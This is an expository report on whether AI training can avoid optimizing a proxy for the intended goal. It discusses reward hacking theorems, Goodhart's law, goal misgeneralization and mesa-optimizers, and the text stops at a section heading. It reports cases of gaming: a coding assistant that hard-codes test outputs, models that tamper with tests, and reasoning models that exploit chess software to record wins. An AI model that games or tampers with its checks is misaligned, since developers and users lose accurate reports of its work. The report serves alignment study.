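# Whether any training procedure can escape optimizing a measurable proxy

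## What training optimizes and what makes a signal a proxy

In machine learning, developers choose a flexible mathematical function, called the model, instead of writing the rules that a program follows. The model's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, which a training procedure changes step by step. A large language model has billions of parameters, none of them set by hand. A computer must be able to calculate the quantity that determines the direction of each change. A training signal is any number or comparison that a procedure computes during training and uses to change the model, such as the error on an example, a reward for a finished task, or a label recording which of two answers a person preferred.

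Developers also have an intended goal, meaning what they want the model to do or care about, whether or not anyone can write it down. For example, a company training a coding assistant wants software that works for the people who will use it. No computer can measure that thousands of times an hour, so the company runs automated tests on the assistant's code and gives a reward when the tests pass. Researchers disagree about whether any training procedure could avoid this kind of substitution, and even more about how much it shapes what the assistant ends up pursuing. Much of that disagreement depends on what happens in a single training step.

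### One training step

The simplest procedures learn from examples. In the first stage of a language model's training, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is a number that grows as the probability of the token that really came next shrinks. Write θ for the parameters and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient, ∇L(θ), is a list of slopes, one per parameter, giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

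θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)

Here α is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size. Evaluating the loss over a whole dataset at every step would take too much computation, so procedures estimate the gradient from a few sampled examples, or even one, as the course notes *Stochastic Gradient Descent* describe. They repeat the step many times.

For many tasks nobody has the right answer to copy. Reinforcement learning lets the model act and then scores the result. The process that does the scoring is the grader, and the model, seen as a rule that maps situations to actions, is the policy. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. For the coding assistant, s is a bug report together with the existing code, and a is the patch that the assistant writes. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the shape that the common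 "policy-gradient" updates share:

Δθ ∝ Ψ ∇ log π(a | s)

The first factor, Ψ, is a single number for how good the outcome was. The second is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more likely. The step makes the action more likely in similar situations if Ψ is positive, and less likely if Ψ is negative.

The formula follows from the goal of raising the expected reward, the sum over all actions of π(a | s) R(a), where R(a) is the reward for action a. Because the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, the gradient of that sum equals the average of R(a) ∇ log π(a | s) over actions sampled from the policy. The procedure can therefore estimate the gradient by sampling some patches, scoring them, multiplying each score by ∇ log π(a | s) for that patch, and averaging the results. The reward is only a multiplier, and its own gradient does not appear. *Foundations of Large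 Language Models* (2025) concludes that the reward need not be differentiable, so any type of reward function can be used. For example, the reward can come from a test suite's pass or fail result or from a person pressing a button.

In practice most procedures subtract a baseline, such as the average reward of other attempts at the same task. Ψ is then the advantage, A: how much better this attempt did than usual. A toy calculation shows the effect. Suppose that, faced with a hard bug, the assistant writes one of only two patches. With probability 0.9 it attempts a real repair, and with probability 0.1 it hard-codes the outputs that the tests check for. The real repairs have so far failed, so the baseline is close to 0. Now the assistant happens to sample the hard-coded patch, the tests pass, the reward is 1, and the advantage is about 1. Language models compute their probabilities from internal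 scores called logits, and a derivation in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives the change in each logit. With step size η, the sampled action's logit changes by ηA(1 − π) and every other action's logit by −ηAπ. With η set at 0.5, the logit of the hard-coded patch rises by 0.45, the other falls by 0.45, and the probability of hard-coding goes from 10% to about 21% in one step. (Real steps are much smaller.)

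This calculation doesn't depend on whether the software works, so a real repair that passed the tests would have earned the same advantage. But the update also depends on what the assistant already tends to do. If it had never sampled the hard-coded patch, the reward available for that patch would have had no effect.

### Three things called optimizing

People describe the training process, the trained model, and the developers as optimizing, and arguments in this area often shift from one to another.

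Training optimizes the signal in that each step aims to lower a loss or raise an expected reward, but this doesn't mean that training reaches the optimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) calls the common belief that training yields a model that satisfies its stated objective the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption". The paper argues that this belief is false in every realistic case because a finite model cannot represent every function, a finite dataset only approximates the world, and developers stop training before it reaches a minimum.

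Training optimizes a model, but the trained model may not optimize anything itself. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. In their example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself runs no search. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. An ordinary image classifier has low error but generally runs no such search. However, a network could learn to run a planning algorithm during training. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, its internal criterion the mesa-objective, and the criterion used by the training process the base objective.

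That definition is strict, and it concerns internal structure, which nobody can determine from behaviour alone. The paper leaves open whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a model to have coherent aims. Most of the dispute needs only a looser sense of "pursue". In this sense, a model pursues an outcome if its actions reliably bring that outcome about across varied situations, including ones that training did not contain. The question then applies to a coding assistant even if no one ever finds a search procedure inside it. It is especially pressing after training, when the base objective no longer affects the outputs and a deployed assistant with fixed parameters acts on whatever training left in them.

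Finally, the developers pursue their own goal in the everyday sense, by picking a signal, looking at the results and revising the tests. Hubinger and colleagues name two problems the developers must solve to reach it. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the intended goal, and inner alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

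### When a signal is a proxy

A proxy is a training signal that stands in for the intended goal and can diverge from it. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r* for the true objective and r̃ for the reward used in training. They call the reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the ordering given by r*, and define the proxy gap as r* − r̃. Ordering matters more than the difference here, because a signal that gave every patch exactly twice its true worth would differ from the goal almost everywhere but still rank the patches correctly. This report therefore uses "proxy gap" to mean the set of cases in which the proxy and the intended goal rank behaviours differently.

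*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) shows how such a gap arises in a real pipeline. The team, which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, turns public code changes into training tasks. It takes a change that a project has accepted and separates the fix from the tests that came with it. The reward is whether those tests pass. To check the tests, the team restores the project to its broken state and requires that they fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. This guarantees that the tests can tell one bad version from one good version, but not that they match the task description. Some descriptions refer to private chat discussions, and some tests require a typographical error in the output because the original programmer made one.

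The proxy can therefore reinforce bad work when a wrong patch passes (a false positive) and penalize good work when a correct patch fails (a false negative). The team also reviewed how one of its models passed the tests. Judged by the tests, the model solved about 60% of the training tasks overall. Runs in which it tampered with the tests passed only 47% of the time, while runs in which it retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time. Given the update formula, these figures suggest that training would discourage tampering and encourage retrieval, though the team disapproves of both. This inference is loose because the model may have tampered mostly on tasks it could not otherwise solve, and a baseline computed for each task would account for that.

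*SpecBench* (2026) measures the disagreement in coding agents. The agents build software with access to tests that check features one at a time, and the software is then scored on held-out tests that combine the features as users would. In a database task, the visible tests might cover three query commands separately, while the held-out tests use all three in one query. The gap is the difference between the two pass rates, and it grows with the complexity of the task. The held-out tests are a better proxy, but still a proxy, so a gap of zero would not prove that the software works.

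Goodhart's law states that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once someone optimizes it. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point in 1975 about statistical regularities that governments use for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, following a 2018 paper by Manheim and Garrabrant. In the regressional kind, the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, so choosing the highest scores also selects for error, as when a coach drafts basketball players on height alone. In the extremal kind, optimization goes beyond the range in which the correlation held. For example, tests written for human programmers may be poor evidence about a program that no human would have written. In the causal kind, someone raises the measure without changing what made it informative. Good software projects tend to have many passing tests, but adding trivial tests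 doesn't improve a project. In the adversarial kind, an agent with its own aims exploits the measure.

All this depends on optimization pressure, which is how far training moves a model from its starting point toward higher scores on the signal. Under light pressure, writing working code may be the assistant's most likely way to pass the tests, in which case the tests work well. The harm under heavy pressure depends on the errors in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when those errors follow a normal distribution and a strong one when extreme errors are common enough.

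### What the training data leave open

A model can go wrong even when its training signal was correct on every example, because a finite set of examples doesn't determine what the model should do on new ones. Generalization is how a trained model behaves on inputs it did not train on. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learning method to one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. It includes the design of the network, its starting parameters, the size and order of the training steps and, for a language model, the effects of earlier training. Maier and colleagues describe an image model that learned to recognize insects from photographs of insects on leaves. It came to associate foliage with insects, and it can fail when an insect appears on a different background.

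Hubinger and colleagues give a cleaner, hypothetical case. An agent trains in mazes where it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward in every training maze. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may head for either. The reward was correct throughout training, so a preference for red would not be due to a faulty reward. Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization.

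The coding assistant is in the same position on every task where the tests are sound. An assistant that aims at working software, one that aims at passing tests and one that imitates the habits of careful programmers can all earn the same reward. They would behave differently on a task with poor tests or none. Tasks where code can pass the tests without working, or work without passing them, favour the assistant that aims at passing tests, but the reward signal alone does not determine how much a few such tasks count against many ordinary ones.

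### Three claims in one

"Every training procedure optimizes a proxy" sounds like a single thesis. As a worry about what models will want, it combines three:

1. Every training procedure changes the model by means of a signal that a computer can calculate.
2. That signal differs from the intended goal.
3. The difference passes into what the model pursues.

The first claim is nearly true by definition if any number or comparison counts as a signal, so we learn little from it. It is more informative if it means that every procedure pushes the model toward a high score on something, but that is less obvious for methods that have no reward function.

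The gap between the training signal and what developers want varies with the task. Developers who want a program that wins at chess can compute who won, and that signal seems to leave nothing out. For working software, the Qwen Team hold that every test or judge they could build is only a proxy for what people intend, partly because people often cannot state their full expectations until a counterexample exposes an omission. Formal impossibility results also suggest this. Even if developers cannot close the gap, they can narrow it. When the team filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored the model for illegitimate shortcuts, the share of benchmark problems it solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

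The view that proxies make misaligned models unavoidable depends on all three claims. If the third is false, errors in the signal may waste training or lower the quality of the work, but they do not determine the model's goals. People who hold the rival view can accept most of the first two claims and mainly reject the third. The best-known source of this view is Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which describes reward as something that reshapes a policy, not as the goal the policy acquires. Even if the third claim is false, a model can still learn the wrong goal. The agent that runs to red objects did so without picking up any error from its reward.

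The third claim also has weaker and stronger versions. The weakest is that errors in the signal leave some trace in behaviour, as in the toy calculation, where one lucky pass doubled the chance of hard-coding. A stronger version is that the model comes to aim at passing tests wherever it finds them. The strongest is that it comes to aim at the reward itself, and would give up working software to get it. The Qwen Team observed specification gaming, often called reward hacking, which means reaching a high score by a solution that the developers did not intend. A hard-coded patch is compatible with all three versions, and also with a narrow habit that never appears outside the training tasks.

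## The case that every training procedure optimizes a proxy

People who think that no training procedure can avoid a proxy argue that all methods share a structure that always leaves a gap between the training signal and the intended goal, and that this gap will show up in the behavior of a model trained hard on the signal. Maier and colleagues start from the mathematics of learning and conclude that developers of general-purpose systems need a principled limit on how far they optimize. Other researchers have proved theorems about single steps of the argument, and these theorems are easier to check than the whole argument.

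### Learning as one minimization

Maier and colleagues start from a framework by the researchers Hu and Xing, which writes many kinds of learning as one problem:

minimize over θ:  L̃(f_θ) = Ẽ(f_θ) + c Ω(f_θ)

f_θ is the model with parameters θ. The experience term Ẽ measures how badly the model does in training. It is the prediction error when the model learns from examples, and the negative of the reward in reinforcement learning. The regularization term Ω penalizes solutions that tend to behave badly, such as those with very large parameters, and c sets the weight of this penalty. The tilde marks a quantity computed on the finite training data. L, without the tilde, is the same objective averaged over the situations the model will meet after deployment. For the coding assistant, L̃ covers the bug reports in the training set, while L covers everything users will send.

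In this notation, the Objective Satisfaction Assumption is the belief that the trained model, f_θ̂, minimizes L over all possible functions. That is a demanding standard, because the comparison includes functions that no network of the chosen design could represent. To show how a model falls short of it, Maier and colleagues compare the trained model with three others. Write f* for the best function of all, θ* for the parameters that would do best in deployment, and θ̃* for the parameters that do best on the training data. Then:

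L(f_θ̂) − L(f*) = [L(f_θ̂) − L(f_θ̃*)] + [L(f_θ̃*) − L(f_θ*)] + [L(f_θ*) − L(f*)]

The first bracket is the optimization error, which would arise if the coding assistant's training budget ran out. The second is the estimation error, which would arise if its bug reports came mostly from a few popular projects. The third is the approximation error, which would arise if no network of its size could repair every bug.

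The first bracket can be negative, although the paper's argument that a single nonzero term is enough to refute the assumption relies on none of these terms being negative. The parameters θ̃* are best on the training data, not in deployment, so stopping training early can produce a model that does better in deployment than θ̃* would. Developers often stop early for this reason. The paper's conclusion still holds, because no setting of the parameters beats θ* in deployment. If the network cannot match f*, the trained model must fall short too.

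Of the three errors, the estimation error matters most to the dispute. Limited data change the objective itself, because L̃ doesn't measure behaviour in situations missing from the training data, whereas a network that is too small or a run that is too short only fails to reach the objective. Inductive bias then determines how the model behaves in those missing situations, as in the mazes with red doors. Maier and colleagues therefore treat finite data as a second source of misspecification. In this wide sense, any signal computed on a sample is a proxy, even for a goal that developers could write down exactly. This makes the view easier to defend, but much of the explanation now rests on inductive bias, as it does in the rival view.

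The failure of the assumption raises another difficulty for the proxy view. If trained models almost never satisfy their objective, nobody can infer a model's aims from what would maximize its signal. At this stage Maier and colleagues need only the weaker claim that the model will differ from what its developers intended. Later they argue that strong optimization concentrates on models whose signal overstates their true worth, which requires training to get fairly close to the maximum signal. The two positions are compatible, since a procedure can get close enough to exploit errors without reaching an optimum. But how close real procedures get is an empirical question that the error decomposition doesn't answer.

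Maier and colleagues also note that a deployed model can change the situations it will later face, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes. The objective then changes while training minimizes it. They leave this effect out of their argument because the mathematics is still preliminary.

### Why the objective differs from the goal

Maier and colleagues argue that even if training found the perfect minimizer of L, L would still not be what the developers want. Let G(f) be how well a model f satisfies the developers' full intent, and let M(f) be the score that training maximizes, defined as M = exp(−L) so that a low loss gives a high score. M must be an explicit function for training to maximize it, but G includes everything the developers would care about if they thought of it: that the patch works, that colleagues can read it, that it doesn't expose a password, that the assistant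 reports honestly what it did. A proof that the trained model's loss is close to the lowest possible L puts no bound on how far the model falls short on G.

Learning the training signal from people doesn't remove the difficulty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The main model then trains on the reward model's scores. But the reward model is also trained by minimizing a loss on finite data, so it has the same three errors, and its mistakes become part of the main model's training signal.

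In their survey, Wang and colleagues propose a general explanation for such mistakes, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Let z be the long list of features that determine an answer's true worth, such as its truthfulness, safety and tone. The evaluator computes a score e = C(z), where C is a compression that discards most of this information, so many different behaviours receive the same score. For example, a grader that sees only final answers gives the same mark to a sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to this loss of information, the search pressure of training, and the mutual adaptation of model and evaluator, which can entrench blind spots instead of removing them. They apply the hypothesis to human feedback, AI judges (which pass on their own biases) and automatic checkers.

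Any single score compresses, but compression alone does no harm. A score equal to an answer's true worth would discard all the features behind that worth and still rank every answer correctly. The harm comes when C gives equal scores to answers of unequal worth or ranks them in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues give good reasons to expect this in practice, including the limited capacity of reward models, pass-or-fail outcomes, and judges that see only part of the record. These reasons apply to the evaluators that developers build today and don't prove that every evaluator must misrank something.

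### How exact a reward has to be

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, came closer to such a proof. They asked how far a proxy can depart from the true reward before an improvement on the proxy can make things worse. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

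J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, the proxy gap contains at least one pair of policies. An unhackable pair of reward functions is uninteresting if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value, or if the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues looked for other unhackable pairs.

A proxy can differ from the true reward without ever reversing its rankings. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen never reverses the owner's ranking. It only creates some ties and breaks others, such as by favouring a clean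 attic over a clean kitchen when the owner has no preference. If the owner instead values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that rewards all three equally is still safe. It is not safe if the values are 1, 1.5 and 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

The safe cases depend on the robot either always or never cleaning each room. If it can also clean a room with some probability, the proxy that ignores the kitchen can rank a worse robot above a better one. A robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward.

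Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Their first theorem states that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are non-trivial and unhackable on it must be equivalent. A set is open if, from any policy in it, one can change all the action probabilities slightly, in any combination, without leaving the set. A policy's expected reward is a sum over situations and actions, in which each term is the reward for the action times how often the policy takes it there, with later steps counting for less. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, a reward function determines the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. When two reward functions have different directions, some small step increases one and decreases the other, and an open set leaves room to take it. The result still holds for policies that already score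 well on the proxy, and for policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain open sets.

For a finite set of policies, by contrast, the paper's second theorem guarantees that any reward function has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. One way to find such a partner is to rotate the original reward function gradually toward its opposite and stop when two policies first become tied, which has to happen before any ranking reverses. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to this theorem, that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a second reward function can only rank them the same way, the opposite way or equally, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial. The correction is minor, and the result still holds for other finite sets, including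 the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment. However, language models usually choose their words at random, from probabilities that training adjusts continuously.

Strictly, the first theorem doesn't cover language models either. Even a network with billions of parameters has far fewer parameters than there are possible input texts, so the set of policies it can represent contains no open subset of the space of all policies. The geometric reasoning still applies. The proxy and the true reward each have a gradient with respect to the parameters. If both gradients are nonzero at some setting and point in different directions, some small change to the parameters raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. This could be ruled out only if the two gradients pointed in the same direction everywhere, and it is hard to see why they would for a signal such as test results.

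Training may never take a harmful step even if one exists. An ordinary training step follows the proxy's gradient, and a small enough step raises the true reward as long as the angle between the two rewards' gradients is less than 90 degrees. If the robot's parameters are simply the three cleaning probabilities, training on the proxy that ignores the kitchen makes it clean the attic and the bedroom more often and does not change how often it cleans the kitchen. Every training step therefore improves the robot by its owner's standard, even though the pair of rewards is hackable. Skalse and colleagues also caution that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They concede that their definition counts behaviours with a low proxy score and a high true value, which training would rarely find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change.

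The 2026 paper extends the theorem to world models, which are learned simulators that predict how the environment responds to each action. Many procedures train a policy inside one. The paper calls a world model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality. Expected reward depends non-linearly on the simulator's probabilities, so the proof by Skalse and colleagues doesn't transfer. The new proof compares gradients at each policy and covers rewards and simulators together. It shows that on any set of policies that contains an open set, every pair of non-trivial and non-equivalent value functions ranks some policies in opposite orders. Training a coding assistant with a faultless reward but a simulated database can therefore still favour the wrong patch.

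The paper finds that an interesting safe simulator is not guaranteed to exist for finite sets of policies, and presents this as bad news. But in its counterexample, every possible simulator ranks the task's three policies correctly. No simulator there is both safe and interestingly different because none can do any harm.

### From the signal to the model's behaviour

The cleaning robot lost nothing by ignoring the kitchen because time spent in the attic took no time from anywhere else. Real systems have limited computation and attention, so effort spent on what the signal measures is taken from something else. Wang and Huang (2026) model this tradeoff in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure.

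Their main result has four axioms, which Wang and Huang think no alignment researcher would deny:

- The quality of a task has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a finite budget of effort.

Write eᵢ for the effort that the agent puts into dimension i, wᵢ for how much the developers value that dimension, and gᵢ(eᵢ) for the quality that the effort produces, with diminishing returns. The developers want the largest possible sum of wᵢ gᵢ(eᵢ). The agent behaves as if it were maximizing the same sum with different weights. Let rᵢ be the weight that the evaluation gives to a measured dimension. The agent's effective weight is then

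λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ  if the evaluation measures dimension i, and

(1 − λ)wᵢ  if it does not.

λ is the share of the agent's behaviour that the evaluation drives. The rest comes from the developers' own objective, which the agent has taken on. Proposition 1 of the paper states that if λ is strictly between 0 and 1 and at least one dimension is unmeasured, the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured dimension, and the total value is lower than the best achievable. If returns are identical across dimensions and every dimension gets some effort, the agent puts strictly less than the ideal effort into each unmeasured one. The proof uses the ratio of each dimension's effective weight to its true weight. This ratio is 1 − λ for every unmeasured dimension and larger for every measured one, so the agent shifts effort toward the measured dimensions.

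A small case shows how much this costs. Suppose that the coding assistant's work has two dimensions, correctness and readability, and that the evaluation measures only correctness. Let all weights be 1, let the budget be 1, and let quality be the square root of effort. The assistant then maximizes √e₁ + (1 − λ)√e₂ with e₁ + e₂ = 1. At the maximum, the last bit of effort must be worth the same in both dimensions, which gives √e₂ = (1 − λ)√e₁. The developers receive

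√e₁ + √e₂ = (2 − λ) / √(1 + (1 − λ)²),

while an even split would give them √2, or about 1.414.

| λ | Effort on correctness | Effort on readability | Value to the developers | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% | 1.412 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 1.342 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1% | 1.095 | 23% |

The proposition implies that some loss is unavoidable for every λ above 0. When λ is small, the loss is roughly λ²/8, so halving the evaluation's influence cuts the loss to about a quarter. A developer would hardly notice a loss of 0.1%. Even as λ approaches 1, the loss in this example stays below 30%, because the work on correctness still has some value.

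The conclusion therefore depends on λ, which Wang and Huang assume is positive. This assumes the claim in dispute, that the difference between signal and goal passes into what the trained model pursues. They defend the assumption through the third axiom, arguing that alignment training could never work if an agent's behaviour did not respond to the evaluation. But an agent can respond in two ways. The evaluation may change the model's parameters during training, or the trained model may divide its effort according to what the evaluation rewards. Alignment training needs only the first kind of response, and λ describes the second. Suppose that an assistant trained on test results came to aim at working, readable code because its inductive bias led it to generalize that way. Its training would have been effective, but λ would be close to 0.

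Wang and Huang propose to estimate λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. This is a sensible test for an agent that works differently when it expects to be graded, but it would miss a fixed habit. An assistant that had learned to write unreadable code everywhere would behave the same in both conditions, so the estimated λ would be near 0 even though the signal had done its full damage. Their formal model also allows for only two influences, the evaluation and the true objective, so it cannot represent an agent that acquired some other aim, like the one that learned to run toward red objects.

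The second axiom also proves less than it seems to, because an evaluation with fewer dimensions than the quality it measures can still rank outcomes correctly. If the evaluation in the example returned the sum of correctness and readability, an agent that maximized this single score would split its effort ideally between the two. Wang and Huang consider the objection that one judge could assess all of an agent's work, and they answer that a single score loses the most information. It does lose information, but it may still preserve the ranking. In their model, the distortion comes from giving unmeasured dimensions no weight. Many test suites do this, but it doesn't follow from the evaluation being finite.

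The paper also covers agents that use tools, such as a web browser or a database. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of quality dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every tool and every pair adds one dimension, 100 tools produce 5,050 dimensions. An evaluation team that covered ten dimensions per tool would cover about 20% of them, and with 1,000 tools about 2%. Wang and Huang conclude that the distortion must keep growing as coverage shrinks.

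The paper's assumptions imply falling coverage but not growing distortion. If the worked example is extended to 100 dimensions with only one measured, and every weight stays at 1 and λ at 0.5, the loss is about 0.5%. That is less than the 5% when the evaluation measured one dimension of two, because a single favoured dimension draws little effort away from the other 99. If that dimension instead carries a reward weight of 100, equal to the true weights of all the dimensions combined, the loss is about 80%. The loss therefore depends on how much of the reward comes from the measured part, which coverage alone doesn't determine. A corollary in the paper has a similar fault. It predicts too little effort on a measured dimension whenever the evaluation weights it below its true value. But in the two-dimensional example with λ at 0.5, lowering the reward weight on correctness to 0.9 still leaves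 78% of the effort there, well above the ideal 50%. Proposition 1 is the part of the paper to rely on.

### How large the damage can be

The worked example may understate the problem, since it describes a single choice with diminishing returns. Where actions have long-term consequences, a small error in the reward can destroy nearly all the value. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) construct a three-state example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. An agent begins in an ordinary state with a reward of 0 per step, and its attempts to leave rarely succeed. When one does, the agent reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to a goal state with a large reward. After the goal, it returns to the start.

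Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the ordinary state at each attempt, and the goal's reward is 100. An agent that always moves on takes about 102 steps per round trip and averages 0.97 per step, the best possible average. Suppose also that the proxy is correct everywhere except in the intermediate state, where it gives 5 instead of −1, an error of 6 points on a scale that runs to 100. The round trip then earns a proxy reward of about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The policy with the highest proxy reward therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst average any policy can have.

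Marklund and colleagues argue that ordinary methods produce this kind of error. People often choose things for what they lead to. For example, someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream to be healthy. A standard way of learning rewards from choices assumes that people compare only immediate rewards, so it assigns the value of the end to the means. The paper proves that, given unlimited comparisons of single steps from the same state, the learned reward differs from the long-term value of each state only by a constant. In the three-state example, an agent that maximizes such a reward follows the worst policy whenever the goal's reward is greater than about 1.01.

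This result holds only if the agent finds the optimal policy for the proxy, which real training may not do. The environment must also have a valuable state that the agent can visit only rarely and a tempting one where it can remain. The paper suggests that real environments commonly have this structure, but it proves the theorem only for its example.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a bound that shows how the size of the damage depends on the length of the task. Suppose that each step earns between 0 and 1. Let h be the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count, so that the total reward is at most h. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator misplaces at any step. Then no two policies can differ by more than

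B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

in one direction according to the simulator and also by more than B in the other direction in reality. For a simulator that misplaces 1% of the probability, B is 1 when the horizon is 11 steps. When the horizon is 100 steps, B is almost 50 out of a possible 100. The paper includes a two-state environment in which the reversal is exactly this large, so the bound cannot be improved. The same simulator can thus be nearly harmless for short tasks and useless for ranking policies on long ones. Whether developers can tell in advance where a proxy will break down is a separate problem, which bears on proposals to limit optimization.

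### Signals that match the goal

The premise that a signal always differs from the goal has plausible exceptions, such as chess. If the goal is a program that wins as often as possible, and the program can only choose legal moves, the results of its games rank policies exactly as the goal does. Skalse and colleagues' theorem then poses no problem, since the reward used in training is the true reward. The program will still lose some games, because the error terms that Maier and colleagues describe apply to any objective, but these errors do not direct it toward a different goal.

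The exception depends on that restriction to legal moves. Maier and colleagues cite tests in which researchers told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to win against a strong chess engine. The models often inferred that they could not win by legal play, then exploited flaws in the software running the game to register a win. These tests involved instructions to finished models, not a training signal, but the same problem applies to training. A program that only picks moves has to win at chess for the software to record a win, whereas an agent that can edit files can get a win recorded without winning, and the training signal depends on what is recorded.

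Machine-checked proofs are a similar case. A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a formally written proof against fixed rules of logic. If the goal is a valid proof of a given formal statement and the checker has no bugs, the checker accepts a proof exactly when it meets the goal. Wang and Huang concede that formal verification could in principle cover every dimension of quality, though they consider this unrealistic for general AI. Most of the automatic checking that Wang and colleagues criticize is different, because the grader checks only the final answer and cannot distinguish a derivation from a guess. Even with a bug-free checker, the formal statement may fail to capture the theorem that the mathematician had in mind, and a valid proof may be too obscure to teach anyone anything.

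These exceptions hold because the goal is narrow. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the developers' real standard is their broad values, a reward for a narrow task is only a proxy for those values, and by their theorem, the pair is hackable unless the two are equivalent. The broader standard hardly matters for a chess program, which can do little that its developers would mind, but it matters much more for an agent with access to a company's computers. The claim that every signal is a proxy is therefore false, but it becomes more plausible as the range of actions widens and the goal includes more of what people care about.

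Reward functions could also introduce error if some goals cannot be written as rewards. According to the reward hypothesis, proposed by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, this never happens, because everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly when this is true. The paper treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are records of everything the agent observes and does, and over gambles between histories. Such preferences correspond to a reward that depends only on the latest step if and only if they satisfy five axioms.

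Four of these are the classical axioms of rational choice from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The preferences must compare any two options, they must not run in circles, mixing two options with the same third option must not reverse their order, and for any three ranked options some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one. The fifth axiom, which is new, concerns time. Placing the same step t in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. The value u of a history then has the familiar form of a reward plus a discounted future:

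u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Some ordinary goals violate these axioms. Suppose that a company wants the cheapest patches whose average failure rate is at most 1%. It prefers option A, which costs 10 and fails 1% of the time, to option B, which costs 5 and fails 2% of the time. But if half of its patches must come from option C, which costs 20 and never fails, the company prefers B for the other half, because both mixtures meet the limit and the one with B is cheaper. No single reward with a fixed penalty for failure reproduces both preferences. Or suppose that the company accepts tabs in both of two files, or spaces in both, but not a mixture. A reward that depends only on the latest step cannot express this, because the right choice in the second file depends on the first. Bowling and colleagues note that a richer record can fix this kind of problem. In this example, a reward that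 also depends on the first file's style can express the company's preference.

Maier and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same classical axioms. Experiments show that people's choices systematically violate these axioms, so even one person rarely has a coherent G for a signal to match. Bowling and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that someone can choose inconsistently and still state a consistent goal. That reply is convincing for a chess result or a formal proof, but weaker for a general assistant, because its developers mostly learn what they want from the choices that people make.

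For goals that do satisfy the axioms, an exact reward exists, so expressing the goal as a single number does not necessarily create a gap between the goal and the reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies can vary freely, any non-trivial reward that isn't equivalent to the exact one will misrank at least one pair of policies. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for constructing the exact reward, but it requires the complete set of preferences as input, which developers don't have when the goal is working software.

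## The case that inductive bias, not the signal, decides what a model values

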